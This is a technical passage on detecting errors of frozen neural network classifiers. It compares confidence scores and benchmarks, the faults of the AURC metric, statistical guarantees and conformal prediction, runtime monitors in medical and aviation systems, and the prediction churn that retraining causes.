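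Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is hard to beat for failure detection but far from sufficient. Failure AUROC was above 0.75 on every dataset, much better than chance (0.5), but a threshold that flagged 20% of the correct predictions still missed a large share of the errors on most datasets.

### ImageNet with ten networks

In the benchmark by Hofman and colleagues, the retrained models have a small advantage on familiar images. Hofman and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet for each method and repeated each experiment three times. They measured the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which is the average accuracy of the accepted predictions over all rejection rates. It is close to 1 minus AURC, so higher is better. The last two columns are AUROCs for detecting foreign images. Near images show objects resembling ImageNet classes, and far images show textures, plants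 and animals.

| Method | Accuracy-rejection area | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| Laplace | 0.916 | 0.785 | 0.821 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.921 | 0.773 | 0.780 |
| Variational Bayesian network | 0.930 | 0.748 | 0.778 |
| Deep ensemble of ten networks | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 |

On average over all thresholds, about 65 of every 1,000 accepted predictions are wrong with the ensemble and 73 with the original network. The Bayesian network, with 100 runs per image, makes about 3 fewer errors per 1,000 than the original network. Hofman and colleagues don't report the models' accuracies, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from the models making fewer errors overall.

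The ensemble may be at a disadvantage here because its ten members all started from the same pretrained weights and differed only through the randomness of fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, where the networks started from different random weights, the ensemble's area was 0.997, compared with 0.993 for a single network, or about 3 errors per 1,000 accepted predictions instead of 7. The Bayesian network did worse than the single network, at 0.982.

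Temperature scaling lowered the area on ImageNet from 0.927 to 0.914. It can't change the predicted class, so the entire drop comes from a worse ranking of predictions. The benchmark ranks predictions by entropy, and the researchers chose the temperature to maximize likelihood. Cattelan and Silva had already found that choosing it this way works poorly for detecting errors.

Part of Laplace's loss has a similar cause. When Hofman and colleagues ranked the same Laplace predictions by their highest probability instead of by entropy, AURC fell from 84.3 to 77.7. The Bayesian network's AURC rose from 70.2 to 80.0, so Laplace did better than the Bayesian network when both were ranked by highest probability. Laplace was still behind the original network, whose AURC was about 73 with entropy. Hofman and colleagues don't state which Laplace variant they used, but they cite *Laplace Redux*, whose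 software by default treats only the last layer as uncertain.

These results cover one network design and two datasets, and the choice of score can reverse the order of methods that differ by less than 0.02. The ensemble, however, had the lowest AURC on ImageNet with all three uncertainty measures the researchers tried, and they recommend ensembles to practitioners who need one method for every task.

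### Degraded images and new sites

A frozen network with a plain score can cope better with a change of conditions than a retrained one. For the vision transformer in FD-Shifts, the AURC values were:

| Test images | MSP | Dropout averaging | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, familiar hospitals | 0.09 | 0.05 | 1.23 |
| Tissue slides, new hospital | 62.5 | 304 | 95.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.48 |
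| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 9.77 | 18.2 | 16.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 14.2 | 13.7 | 21.4 |
| CIFAR-100, new sub-types of known classes | 70.0 | 76.3 | 158 |

Dropout averaging was slightly better than MSP on all the familiar images here and worse under every shift. It failed severely at the new hospital, where the transformer behind the dropout score was 60.5% accurate, compared with 83.4% for the one behind MSP. Both were 99.6% accurate at the familiar hospitals, so testing on familiar images did not reveal the difference. Jaeger and colleagues had chosen the learning rates on familiar images, and the dropout version got a rate three times as high. That may have damaged useful features from the pretraining, in which case the fault is not in dropout itself.

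With convolutional networks, dropout averaging lowered AURC on corrupted images from 93.0 to 81.4 on CIFAR-10 and from 289 to 269 on CIFAR-100. The improvement came mostly from fewer errors rather than better detection, since on corrupted CIFAR-10 images accuracy rose from 72.8% to 75.0% while failure AUROC was almost the same with and without dropout averaging (0.866 and 0.865). At the new hospital, dropout averaging did slightly worse than MSP even with the convolutional network (151 against 143).

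Another method in the benchmark, Deep Gamblers, trains the network with an extra output for declining to answer. Its versions beat MSP on slides from the familiar hospitals, with AURCs of 4.1 and 4.3 against 10.1, but did worse than MSP at the new hospital, with 218 and 273 against 143. ConfidNet, which left its network unchanged, had the best AURC there, 132.

The three benchmarks tested deep ensembles at new sites only on colon tissue slides, where the training and test images came from different clinical centers. The ensemble raised accuracy there by 1.5 points. None of the benchmarks tested ensembles on corrupted images. Daxberger and colleagues' results for ensembles on shifted images concern calibration, not the ranking of errors.

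### Unknown classes

Scores that measure unfamiliarity compare better with MSP when the inputs include objects of unknown classes. Jaeger and colleagues added 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, all counted as errors, to a CIFAR-100 test and removed the CIFAR-100 images that the network had misclassified. The vision transformer's AURC was 238 with MSP and 219 with the Mahalanobis score. Both values are high because more than half of the remaining images are errors by definition, and even a perfect score would have an AURC of 189. The Mahalanobis score therefore removed almost 40% of the avoidable part of MSP's AURC. On ordinary CIFAR-100 images, however, its AURC was 50% higher than MSP's.

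Even on unknown classes, the Mahalanobis score sometimes did worse than MSP, with an AURC of 470 against 456 when the foreign images were house numbers. Dropout averaging made almost no difference to the convolutional network when CIFAR-10 images were added to CIFAR-100 (311 against 312 for MSP). Li and colleagues object that features learned for one task may not reveal foreign inputs, and this applies to all these scores.

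In the ImageNet benchmark, the post-hoc Laplace method matched an ensemble of ten retrained networks at detecting far images (AUROC 0.821 and 0.820) and near images (0.785 and 0.783). The Bayesian network was no better than the original network on far images and worse on near ones. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC for far images was 0.928 for the ensemble, 0.912 for the original network and 0.901 for Laplace, so Laplace may not match ensembles on other networks.

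How disagreement is measured also matters. For the same ten ImageNet networks, Hofman and colleagues replaced the average with a range for each class, from the lowest to the highest probability that any of the ten gave it. Scoring images by how much the entropy could vary within those ranges raised the near-OOD AUROC from 0.783 to 0.800 and the far-OOD AUROC from 0.820 to 0.828, with no further training. The near-OOD gain is larger than the ensemble's gain over the single network.

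### Laplace inside an ensemble

The Laplace approximation describes the uncertainty around one set of trained weights, while an ensemble samples several quite different sets. Combining the two looks promising, and the library by Lafage and colleagues makes it possible with little extra code. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, tested the combination on small photographs, movie-review sentences and molecules. For each task and network design, they trained 30 networks and built ensembles of up to 20, with and without a Gaussian around each member's weights.

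The researchers ranked five methods from 1 (best) to 5 by how much probability they gave to the correct answers, and averaged the ranks over the tasks. With a single network, last-layer Laplace averaged 3.1 and the plain network 4.6. With ten networks, the plain ensemble averaged 2.2 and the ensemble with Laplace 3.5. The plain ensemble was also better calibrated than the one with Laplace. A likely reason is that single networks tend to be overconfident and averaging already corrects this, so adding uncertainty to each member makes the ensemble underconfident.

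The Gaussians helped slightly on out-of-distribution data, but often made results worse on familiar data. Jordahn and colleagues measured probabilities and calibration, but not how well the scores separate errors from correct predictions. Their results suggest that Laplace is most useful for a single frozen network, and that someone who has already trained ten networks has little reason to add it.

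### Faults of AURC and proposed replacements

Most of these comparisons depend on AURC, which averages over thresholds that nobody would use and has several other known faults. One is that it mixes the classifier's accuracy with how well its confidence scores rank correct predictions above errors. In 2019, Yonatan Geifman and colleagues proposed the excess AURC, which subtracts the lowest AURC possible at the classifier's accuracy. Jaeger and colleagues object that this brings back the problem with failure AUROC, because it no longer penalizes a method for adding errors.

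Excess AURC also depends on accuracy. A random score has an AURC equal to the error rate, 1 − *a*, so its excess is −*a* ln *a*. Multiplied by 1,000, that is 228 for a network with 73.3% accuracy and 49 for one with 95%, so an excess of 30 would be good for the first network and poor for the second. Cattelan and Silva corrected for this in their study of 84 classifiers by dividing the excess by its value for a random score. For the CIFAR-100 networks above, this rescaled AURC is 0.147 for ConfidNet and 0.161 for dropout averaging, so ConfidNet ranks predictions better even though its AURC is worse.

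Software can also compute AURC wrongly when many predictions have the same score. Suppose 600 of 1,000 predictions have a probability that rounds to exactly 1, and 6 of those 600 are wrong. No threshold can separate them, so the monitor accepts either all 600, with a 1% error rate, or none. Together, the 600 predictions should add 6.0 to AURC.

Jaeger and colleagues found two faults in earlier programs. Geifman's code treated tied predictions as if they had an order. In the example, the 600 predictions would add 33.1 if the six errors happened to come first and 0.04 if they came last. The code by Corbière and colleagues let the risk drop to zero below the lowest coverage that a threshold could reach, so the same 600 predictions would add nothing, which favored scores with many ties at the top. The corrected program accepts tied predictions together and uses the risk at the lowest reachable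 coverage for all coverages below it.

A third fault of AURC is how heavily it weights the most confident errors. Among 1,000 predictions, an error at rank 1 adds 7.5 to AURC and an error at rank 500 adds 0.7. Some emphasis on confident errors is reasonable, since they are the hardest to catch. But if the image at rank 1 is mislabeled in the test set, that one labeling mistake adds as much to AURC as about eleven real errors in the middle of the ranking.

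Jeremias Traub and colleagues, including Jaeger, proposed a replacement in 2024. Their generalized risk divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all predictions instead of only the accepted ones, which gives the rate of silent failures. If a monitor accepts 100 of 1,000 predictions and 5 of those are wrong, the selective risk is 5% and the generalized risk is 0.5%. An error at rank 1 then counts only twice as much as an error in the middle.

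The area under the generalized risk curve, averaged over all coverages, has a simple relation to accuracy *a* and failure AUROC *A*:

$$a(1-a)(1-A)+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

The first term penalizes errors ranked above correct predictions, and the second depends only on accuracy. For the four CIFAR-100 results, the formula gives about 60 for MSP and 57 for ConfidNet on the network trained with dropout, 55 for MSP on the network trained without dropout, and 53 for dropout averaging. The order is the same as with AURC, and the gain from ConfidNet is again smaller than the gain from a more accurate network. Like AURC, the new measure averages over every possible threshold.

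## From a score to an alarm with a known miss rate

A monitor in use raises an alarm when a prediction's confidence score falls below a single threshold. To choose the threshold, the monitor's maker runs the frozen network on labeled inputs from outside the training set and computes a confidence score for each prediction. After choosing it, the maker counts the errors that raise no alarm.

In *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring*, Weiss and Tonella (2021) recommend setting the threshold to allow a fixed share of false alarms, such as 5% of correct predictions. With 10,000 correct validation predictions, the threshold is then roughly the 500th lowest score. They advise against choosing the threshold that best separates known errors from correct predictions, because those errors may not resemble the ones that unknown conditions will cause. Since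 their method uses only false alarms, the miss rate, which is the share of errors that raise no alarm, has to be measured separately.

Suppose a network is wrong on 1% of 100,000 inputs, and its monitor flags 90% of the errors and 5% of the correct predictions:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Correct predictions | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
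| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

The monitor cuts silent failures from 1,000 to 100, and about 0.11% of the accepted predictions are wrong. But someone has to deal with 5,850 alarms, of which 15% are real. If the network were wrong on only 0.1% of inputs, the same monitor would raise 5,085 alarms to catch 90 errors, and fewer than 2% of the alarms would be real. With the same monitor, a more accurate network therefore has a larger share of false alarms, and people who see mostly false alarms may stop checking them.

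Few scores are as good as the one in this example. If the scores of correct and wrong predictions follow Gaussians with the same spread, catching 90% of errors at 5% false alarms requires a failure AUROC of 0.98. A score with an AUROC of 0.90, which is more typical of MSP, catches only 57% of the errors at the same false-alarm rate and misses about 430 of the 1,000.

The right threshold also depends on what an alarm triggers. A false alarm on a CT scan takes up a few minutes of a radiologist's time, but one in a car may make it stop in traffic. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) warn in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint study by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the flight-software company Daedalean, that finding a safe state to fall back to may be the hardest part of the design. Standing still is easy, but it may not be safe on a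 highway or a runway.

### How many test cases a guarantee takes

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give a procedure that guarantees a maximum error rate among accepted predictions for a network that is already trained. The user chooses the error rate and a small probability δ that the guarantee turns out to be false. If *m* accepted test cases contain *k* errors, the highest error rate still compatible with the test is the solution *b* of

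$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{m}{j}\,b^{j}(1-b)^{m-j}=\delta$$

The left side is the probability of seeing *k* errors or fewer if the true error rate is *b*. If the test finds no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − *b*)ᵐ = δ. To claim an error rate under 0.1% with 95% confidence, the maker therefore needs 2,995 accepted predictions with no errors, the smallest *m* for which 0.999ᵐ is at most 0.05. With one error, the maker needs about 4,740 predictions, and with two, about 6,290.

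A monitor is likely to pass such a test only if its true error rate is well below the claimed limit. If the true rate is 0.05%, half the limit, the chance of getting through 2,995 cases without an error is only 22%. At 0.01% it is 74%. A limit ten times stricter takes about ten times as many cases. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a factory that wants fewer than 1 in 10,000 products to leave the plant with a defect. Showing this for the products that the monitor lets through takes 29,956 in a row without a defect.

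These numbers hold only if the maker fixed the threshold before the test. Geifman and El-Yaniv instead search for it on the test data. Their algorithm sorts the cases by confidence, tries the middle one as a threshold, then raises coverage if the bound meets the target and lowers it if not. Each attempt is another chance for a bad threshold to pass by luck, so the algorithm divides δ by the number of attempts. With 5,000 to 8,000 cases it makes 13 attempts, which raises the number of error-free cases needed from 2,995 to 5,558. Choosing the threshold on a small separate set and testing it once can require fewer cases.

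Geifman and El-Yaniv used MSP as the score and set δ to 0.001. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, they chose the thresholds on about 25,000 images and checked them on another 25,000:

| Guaranteed error rate | Coverage | Measured error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25.9% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 48.8% | 4.7% |
| 10% | 65.0% | 9.9% |
| 20% | 86.8% | 19.6% |

In all of their experiments, the measured error rate stayed below the guaranteed limit. The guarantee holds for any confidence score, but a poor score lowers coverage, and some error targets cannot be met, such as 5% for MSP on Cattelan and Silva's EfficientNet-V2-XL.

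The same formula bounds the miss rate when it is applied to the network's errors and counts the ones the monitor misses. If a monitor catches 29 errors out of 29, its miss rate is under 10% with 95% confidence. A network that is wrong 1% of the time makes 29 errors in about 2,900 labeled inputs. To show a miss rate under 1% with the same confidence, the monitor has to catch 299 errors out of 299, which takes about 29,900 labeled inputs. If the monitor catches 90 errors out of 100, the measured miss rate is 10%, but the true rate could be as high as 16%. In the example with 100,000 inputs, a 16% miss rate would mean 160 silent failures instead of 100.

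### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction gives another kind of guarantee for a frozen network by attaching a set of possible classes to each prediction. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes the method. The maker needs *n* labeled calibration inputs and a score that is high when a class fits the input badly, such as 1 minus the network's probability for that class. The maker computes this score for the true class of every calibration input, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and uses the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off, where α is the failure rate the maker will tolerate. For a new input, the set contains every class whose score is at or below the cut-off.

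With 99 calibration inputs and an α of 10%, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.80, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.20. The toy classifier gave its photograph 0.72 for cat, 0.27 for dog and 0.01 for truck, so the set contains cat and dog. A monitor can raise an alarm whenever the set does not contain exactly one class, while the system still passes on the original prediction.

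The true class is in the set at least 90% of the time because a new input's score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions among the 99 calibration scores. It therefore lands at or below the 90th in at least 90 cases out of 100. This argument applies however accurate the network is, but, as *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) points out, it depends on the calibration scores being representative of those in deployment.

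The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the maker might have drawn. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the amount by which coverage varies from one set to another. With 99 calibration inputs, the standard deviation is about 3 percentage points, and with 999 it is about 1 point. For a failure rate of 0.1%, the maker needs at least 999 inputs, because with fewer the recipe puts every class in every set. Even with 999, there is a 5% chance that the true failure rate is above 0.3%. To be 95% confident that it is below 0.1%, the maker can use the highest of 2,995 calibration scores as the cut-off. This is the same number as before, because both calculations find the smallest m for which 0.999ᵐ is at most 0.05.

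*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) describes the conformal guarantee as holding on average over test inputs. That average includes inputs with large sets, so the error rate among the predictions a monitor accepts can exceed α. Suppose α is 10% and the monitor accepts the 600 of 1,000 inputs whose sets contain one class. About 100 sets will lack the true class, and if all of these are among the 600, about 17% of the accepted predictions are wrong. Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound applies directly to the accepted predictions, so it suits an alarm better.

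### When the data shift

Both guarantees assume that the test cases and the later inputs come from the same source. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*, show what happens to a threshold when this fails. They developed uncertainty-wizard, a software library that adds uncertainty scores to ordinary networks, and used it to test eight pretrained ImageNet classifiers. They set the MSP threshold to give false alarms on 10% of the correct predictions for ordinary images, then applied it unchanged to corrupted ones. The first three rows are their averages, and the last two follow from them:

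| | Ordinary images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the monitor | 74% | 50% |
| Predictions accepted | 79% | 54% |
| Error rate among accepted predictions | 16% | 25% |
| False alarms among correct predictions | 10% | 19% |
| Errors caught | 51% | 73% |

The monitor caught a larger share of the errors on corrupted images, but there were about twice as many errors, so the error rate among accepted predictions still rose by half. A maker who had guaranteed a rate of 16% would have been wrong. Alarms rose from 21% of inputs to 46%, which could overwhelm the people who handle them. The increase is still useful because an operator can see it without labels.

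In all of Weiss and Tonella's tests, every score they tried made accepted predictions at least as accurate as before, but no score was best in every test. They recommend that developers keep evaluating and adjusting a monitor after deployment. Resetting a threshold doesn't change the network, but the maker needs fresh labeled data to do it properly, and the changed monitor may need its own approval.

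Repetition can break a guarantee even when conditions don't change. A camera that delivers 30 frames per second records 2,995 frames in about 100 seconds, but consecutive frames are nearly identical, so they amount to far fewer than 2,995 independent tests. Cima and colleagues note that errors can persist from frame to frame when the system operates where training data were scarce. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) works toward a weaker guarantee for such data, in which coverage may fall below the target by an amount that the user then has to know.

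### One dangerous kind of failure

A monitor that flags 90% of all errors may still miss most of the worst ones. Suppose that 950 of a bleed detector's 1,000 errors are false "bleed" results on blurred scans and the other 50 are missed bleeds near the base of the skull, which could kill a patient. If the monitor flags 893 of the false results and 7 of the missed bleeds, its average miss rate is 10%, but its miss rate on the potentially fatal errors is 86%.

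No general method can promise the same miss rate for every kind of input. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that, without assumptions about the data, the only way to guarantee coverage for each individual input is to include every class in the set, which is useless. The maker can instead name the dangerous kinds of input in advance and measure the miss rate for each. This can take a lot of data. If the network errs on 1% of scans and 5% of those errors are missed bleeds near the base of the skull, it takes about 58,000 ordinary scans to find 29 such misses. It's more practical to collect scans of these bleeds on purpose and report their miss rate separately, since the collection no longer has the mix of cases a clinic would see.

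### Detection ratings

Engineers can enter a measured miss rate in a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a table with one row for each way a product can fail. They rate each failure for severity, occurrence and detection, usually from 1 to 10, and traditionally multiply the three ratings to decide which failures to work on first. A high detection rating means the failure would probably go unnoticed. A monitor on a frozen network can lower only the detection rating, because it doesn't make the errors themselves rarer or less harmful.

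Companies define their own detection scales. Suppose one company gives a rating of 10 to a failure that nobody would notice, 6 to a miss rate of up to 20%, and 4 to a miss rate of up to 10%. Without a monitor, a missed bleed with a severity of 9 and an occurrence of 4 scores 9 × 4 × 10 = 360. If the monitor has caught 90 errors out of 100, the measured miss rate of 10% would give a rating of 4 and a score of 144. But the true rate could be 16%, so the cautious rating is 6 and the score is 216. A rating of 4 would be justified with 95% confidence only if the monitor missed at most 4 errors out of 100. Missed bleeds near the base of the skull need a separate row with their own miss rate. The rating also assumes that the alarm comes in time to act on it.

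Aviation engineers rate the severity of a failure separately for when it comes with a warning and when it doesn't. Cima and colleagues do this for Daedalean's traffic detector, which uses a network to find other aircraft in camera images. If the system advises a pilot, wrong guidance is Minor when the crew gets a warning, Major without a warning, and Hazardous without a warning when there is also threatening traffic. On an aircraft that flies itself, wrong detection is Hazardous with a warning and Catastrophic without one. A warning helps less there because no pilot is looking out of the window.

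The ratings for the piloted aircraft assume that the crew stay as alert as they would be without the system, which may be optimistic for a system that is nearly always right. The system turns itself off below 300 feet because aircraft on the ground would trigger false alarms. A failure of this shutoff is rated Major, since needless alerts during takeoff or landing add to the crew's workload.

### When the network and its monitor fail together

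The silent failure rate is the network's error rate multiplied by the fraction of those errors that the monitor misses. A miss rate measured on foreign images gives the right result only if the monitor misses the same fraction of the network's errors. Suppose the network has a 1% error rate and the monitor misses 10% of foreign images but half of the network's errors. The silent failure rate is then 0.5%, whereas the miss rate on foreign images would give 0.1%.

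There is good reason to expect it to do worse, because a monitor that reads the network's features depends on the same computation as the prediction. Feature collapse can therefore mislead both at once, as when Li and colleagues' network gave dogs the features of cats. More generally, Cima and colleagues point out that an abnormal image can look normal once it is reduced to a few numbers, even though abnormal numbers do indicate an abnormal image.

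Separate networks can also share a cause of failure, such as similar training data or scans that are hard to read. The brain-bleed detector that Fang and colleagues checked with five other networks was wrong on 592 scans, and all five repeated the error on 138 of them. If each of the five had been wrong on a fifth of scans, independently of the others, the chance that all five would repeat a given error would be 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000, and they would probably have repeated none of the 592.

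*Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) lists as a design principle that a monitor should share no dangerous cause of failure with the network it watches. Its example is a network that inspects car welds in photographs. The monitor ignores the network's internals and checks only whether each photograph is too dark, too bright or too blurred. In an independent test on 11,000 images, it flagged 90% to 100% of the badly degraded images, depending on the type of damage, and 68% to 79% of its alarms were justified. These figures don't give a miss rate for the network's wrong predictions. The monitor would raise no alarm for a clear photograph of an unusual defective weld, even if the network got it wrong.

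*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, describes a more elaborate monitor, developed at NASA for an unmanned aircraft that steers itself along a runway. A network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centerline and its heading. He and Schumann ran the system in a flight simulator under many conditions and used the results to derive rules for the monitor.

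One of the rules uses only a clock. The network had learned from images recorded at 9 a.m., and in the simulator it did well until about 2 p.m. After that, the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway in front of the camera, and tracking effectively stopped working. The monitor therefore allows the system to run only between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m. Shadows don't affect the clock, so this rule shares no cause of failure with the network. But it protects only against a problem the simulations had already exposed, and the hours would presumably need to change with the season and the direction of the runway.

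Other rules can fail for the same reason as the network. One raises an alarm if the aircraft is to the right of the centerline and still pointing right for more than a set time, such as 10 seconds, but it relies on the network's own estimates of position and heading. If the network wrongly places the aircraft on the centerline, the rule raises no alarm while the aircraft rolls toward the edge. Checking the estimates against satellite navigation throughout the run would catch this error. Cima and colleagues describe another taxiing system that does so. Its monitor can stop the aircraft if satellite and inertial navigation show it too far off course, or if a conventional image-processing program disagrees with the network about where the line is.

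Independent checks of this kind are available for taxiing because other instruments can measure the aircraft's position. Spotting another aircraft in a camera image is harder to check, because a monitor that could recognize the network's misses would itself have to be good at finding aircraft. Cima and colleagues conclude that once a monitor gets that complex, it is usually better to put the effort into the main system. The owner of a frozen network doesn't have that option, so for such tasks they must choose between a monitor that shares some of the network's weaknesses and a second detector that takes as much work to develop as the first.

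He and Schumann's monitor can also respond to an alarm by switching networks or handing control to a simpler fallback system. One of their two networks was better overall but failed when dirt covered certain parts of the lens, so the monitor switches to the other when it detects dirt there. It uses the fallback system if neither network is suitable. To limit false alarms, it tolerates brief violations of most rules, and another rule prevents it from switching back and forth too often.

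He and Schumann don't report how many failures the monitor misses. The aircraft's true position is known in simulation, so they could count the runs in which the aircraft strayed too far without an alarm. Each run takes about three minutes, so 2,995 runs would take a little over six days on one machine. The result would apply only to the conditions the simulator reproduces.

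## The argument for leaving a verified network unchanged

A monitor lets a manufacturer keep an imperfect network in use and catch some of its errors. The manufacturer could instead retrain the network to remove some of those errors. The case for leaving the network alone has five steps:

1. Tests, proofs and field records are evidence about one particular function, meaning one fixed assignment of outputs to inputs.
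2. Retraining produces a different function, even when accuracy stays the same.
3. The manufacturer therefore has to produce the evidence again.
4. A prediction-preserving monitor leaves the original function as it was.
5. The old evidence therefore still holds after someone adds the monitor.

The argument is stronger as a claim about the network than as a claim about the product built around it.

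### Evidence about one function

Testing a network on random cases supports a claim about that network's error rate. A proof covers every input in some region, and a field record lists what one device did in use. All three concern one function, however its weights were produced. In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) draw a related contrast between traditional safety standards, which mostly prescribe how to develop a product, and safety cases, which argue from evidence that the finished product is safe.

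Evidence about a training recipe carries over from one network to the next. If a manufacturer has trained twenty networks by the same recipe and all were 94.8% to 95.2% accurate on the same kind of input, the next one will very probably be about 95% accurate too. But the twenty results don't show which inputs it will get wrong.

### Same accuracy, different errors

If a network is replaced by another with the same 95% accuracy, the two can disagree on anywhere from 0% to 10% of inputs, depending on how many errors they share. If they share none, the new network fails on 5% of inputs that the old one got right. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) prove that this disagreement, which researchers call prediction churn, is at most the sum of the two networks' error rates.

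A negative flip is an input that the old network got right and the new one gets wrong, and a positive flip is the reverse. The change in accuracy equals the rate of positive flips minus the rate of negative flips, so equal accuracy only means that the two rates are equal. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the example of a 90% accurate classifier and a 91% accurate successor, which may disagree on between 1% and 19% of inputs.

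Bhojanapalli and colleagues measured where real networks fall in this range by training the same design on the same data several times, varying only the random starting weights, the order of the training images and the random alterations to them. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures. The first of these gives the negative flip rate, which *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines as a share of all test images. The second gives the share of the new network's errors that are negative flips, a measure from *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022).

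| Test images | Accuracy | Churn | Negative flips | Share of new network's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.0% | 5.7% | 2.5% | 41% |
| House numbers | 87.2% | 14.3% | 5.1% | 40% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 15.2% | 4.5% | 19% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.3% | 26.8% | 8.4% | 31% |
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 61.0% | 27.0% | 5.8% | 15% |

On CIFAR-10, about four in ten of the second network's errors were on images that the first network classified correctly, although accuracy varied by only about 0.1 points between runs.

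Removing the randomness from training helps only partly. With identical starting weights and image order, training on a CPU gave the same network every time. On a GPU, the weights drifted apart within 100 training steps, and the trained networks still disagreed on 3.7% of CIFAR-10 images. Most large networks are trained on GPUs or similar chips, so even a faithful repeat of the original training would usually produce a different function.

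Manufacturers normally retrain because they have new data, which adds another source of change. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, trained pairs of classifiers on random resamples of the same chemistry data. Across nine datasets, the paired networks differed in accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 points on average and disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of test molecules. Two resamples share only about 40% of the original examples, so this is a larger change than adding a few new scans to a large collection. The networks and datasets were small, but the pairs still disagreed on 15.2% of test molecules in the largest dataset, which had 4,658 training molecules.

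An update can improve a network's accuracy and still make many previously correct predictions wrong. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, retrained ImageNet classifiers to recognize additional classes. In one experiment the error rate on the original classes fell from 25.6% to 22.3%, but 6.1% of the images in those classes changed from right to wrong (negative flips), while 9.4% changed from wrong to right. In another experiment, with a ResNet-18, ordinary retraining gave 9.2% negative flips, and a training method designed to prevent them reduced this to 6.0%.

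Differences that appear only in use may be more dangerous than flips on a familiar test set. In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues popularized the term underspecification for training procedures that can return many networks with equally good test results but different behavior in use. The two vision transformers that Jaeger and colleagues tested on tissue slides were equally accurate at the familiar hospitals but about 23 points apart at a new one, although their training settings also differed.

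An updated network can be less safe even on inputs it still classifies correctly. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes such inputs, which an attacker can now push into the wrong class with a small change. In Bhojanapalli and colleagues' ImageNet runs, predicted probabilities could also vary a lot between networks that all chose the right class. A threshold set for the old network's scores would therefore need to be reset after retraining.

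### Checking again at a lower price

Retraining calls for new checks, but the manufacturer rarely has to start from nothing. Running a labeled test set through a new network takes only computing time. Unlabeled inputs from the field can help too, because the old and new networks' error counts can differ only where their predictions differ. With 10,000 recorded scans and 5.7% churn, an expert would label the 570 scans where the predictions differ to learn exactly how many more or fewer errors the new network makes on all 10,000.

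Replaying records works less well when the network's outputs affected what happened next. If a network steers a car, the camera images in its log depend on its steering, and a new network that steered differently would have received different images.

Proofs are harder to renew. A typical requirement for an image classifier is that its prediction for a given image stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a fixed amount. Too many images meet that condition to test each one, so a program called a verifier has to analyze them all at once. Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero, and once every ReLU's state is fixed, the network is a weighted sum that the verifier can check exactly. But 300 ReLUs have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of states, too many to check one by one.

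Most complete verifiers use branch and bound to avoid checking every combination of ReLU states separately. The verifier computes a pessimistic bound on the output that holds for all the combinations. If the bound satisfies the requirement, the proof is finished. If not, the verifier picks one ReLU, treats its two states as separate cases, and computes a tighter bound for each. It keeps splitting until every remaining case satisfies the requirement or it finds an input that violates it.

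Existing complete verifiers start over after even a slight change to a network's weights. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that saves the tree of cases from the old proof. In the paper's small example, an output plus 14 must never fall below zero. The verifier's first lower limit on that sum is −7, which is too low to prove the requirement, so it splits the problem four times. It ends with five cases that all pass, having computed nine limits. For a slightly altered network, IVAN can begin with those five cases and compute only five limits. If it also drops splits that helped little the first time, it computes only three.

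IVAN checks every remaining case on the new network, so the old conclusion doesn't transfer. It saves time on the search for a useful set of cases. IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as a verifier starting from scratch on image classifiers, and 3.8 times as fast on networks for aircraft collision avoidance. In the best single instance, verification time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7.

IVAN saves less time the more the network changes. Its speedups on the five image classifiers ranged from 1.9 to 4.4 when the weights were rounded to 16-bit integers, and from 1.25 to 2.0 when they were rounded to 8-bit integers. When Ugare and colleagues randomly perturbed every weight by 10%, IVAN was slower than verifying from scratch on four of the five. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) states that the old and new networks need the same architecture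 and similar weights. A network retrained from new random weights does not meet that condition.

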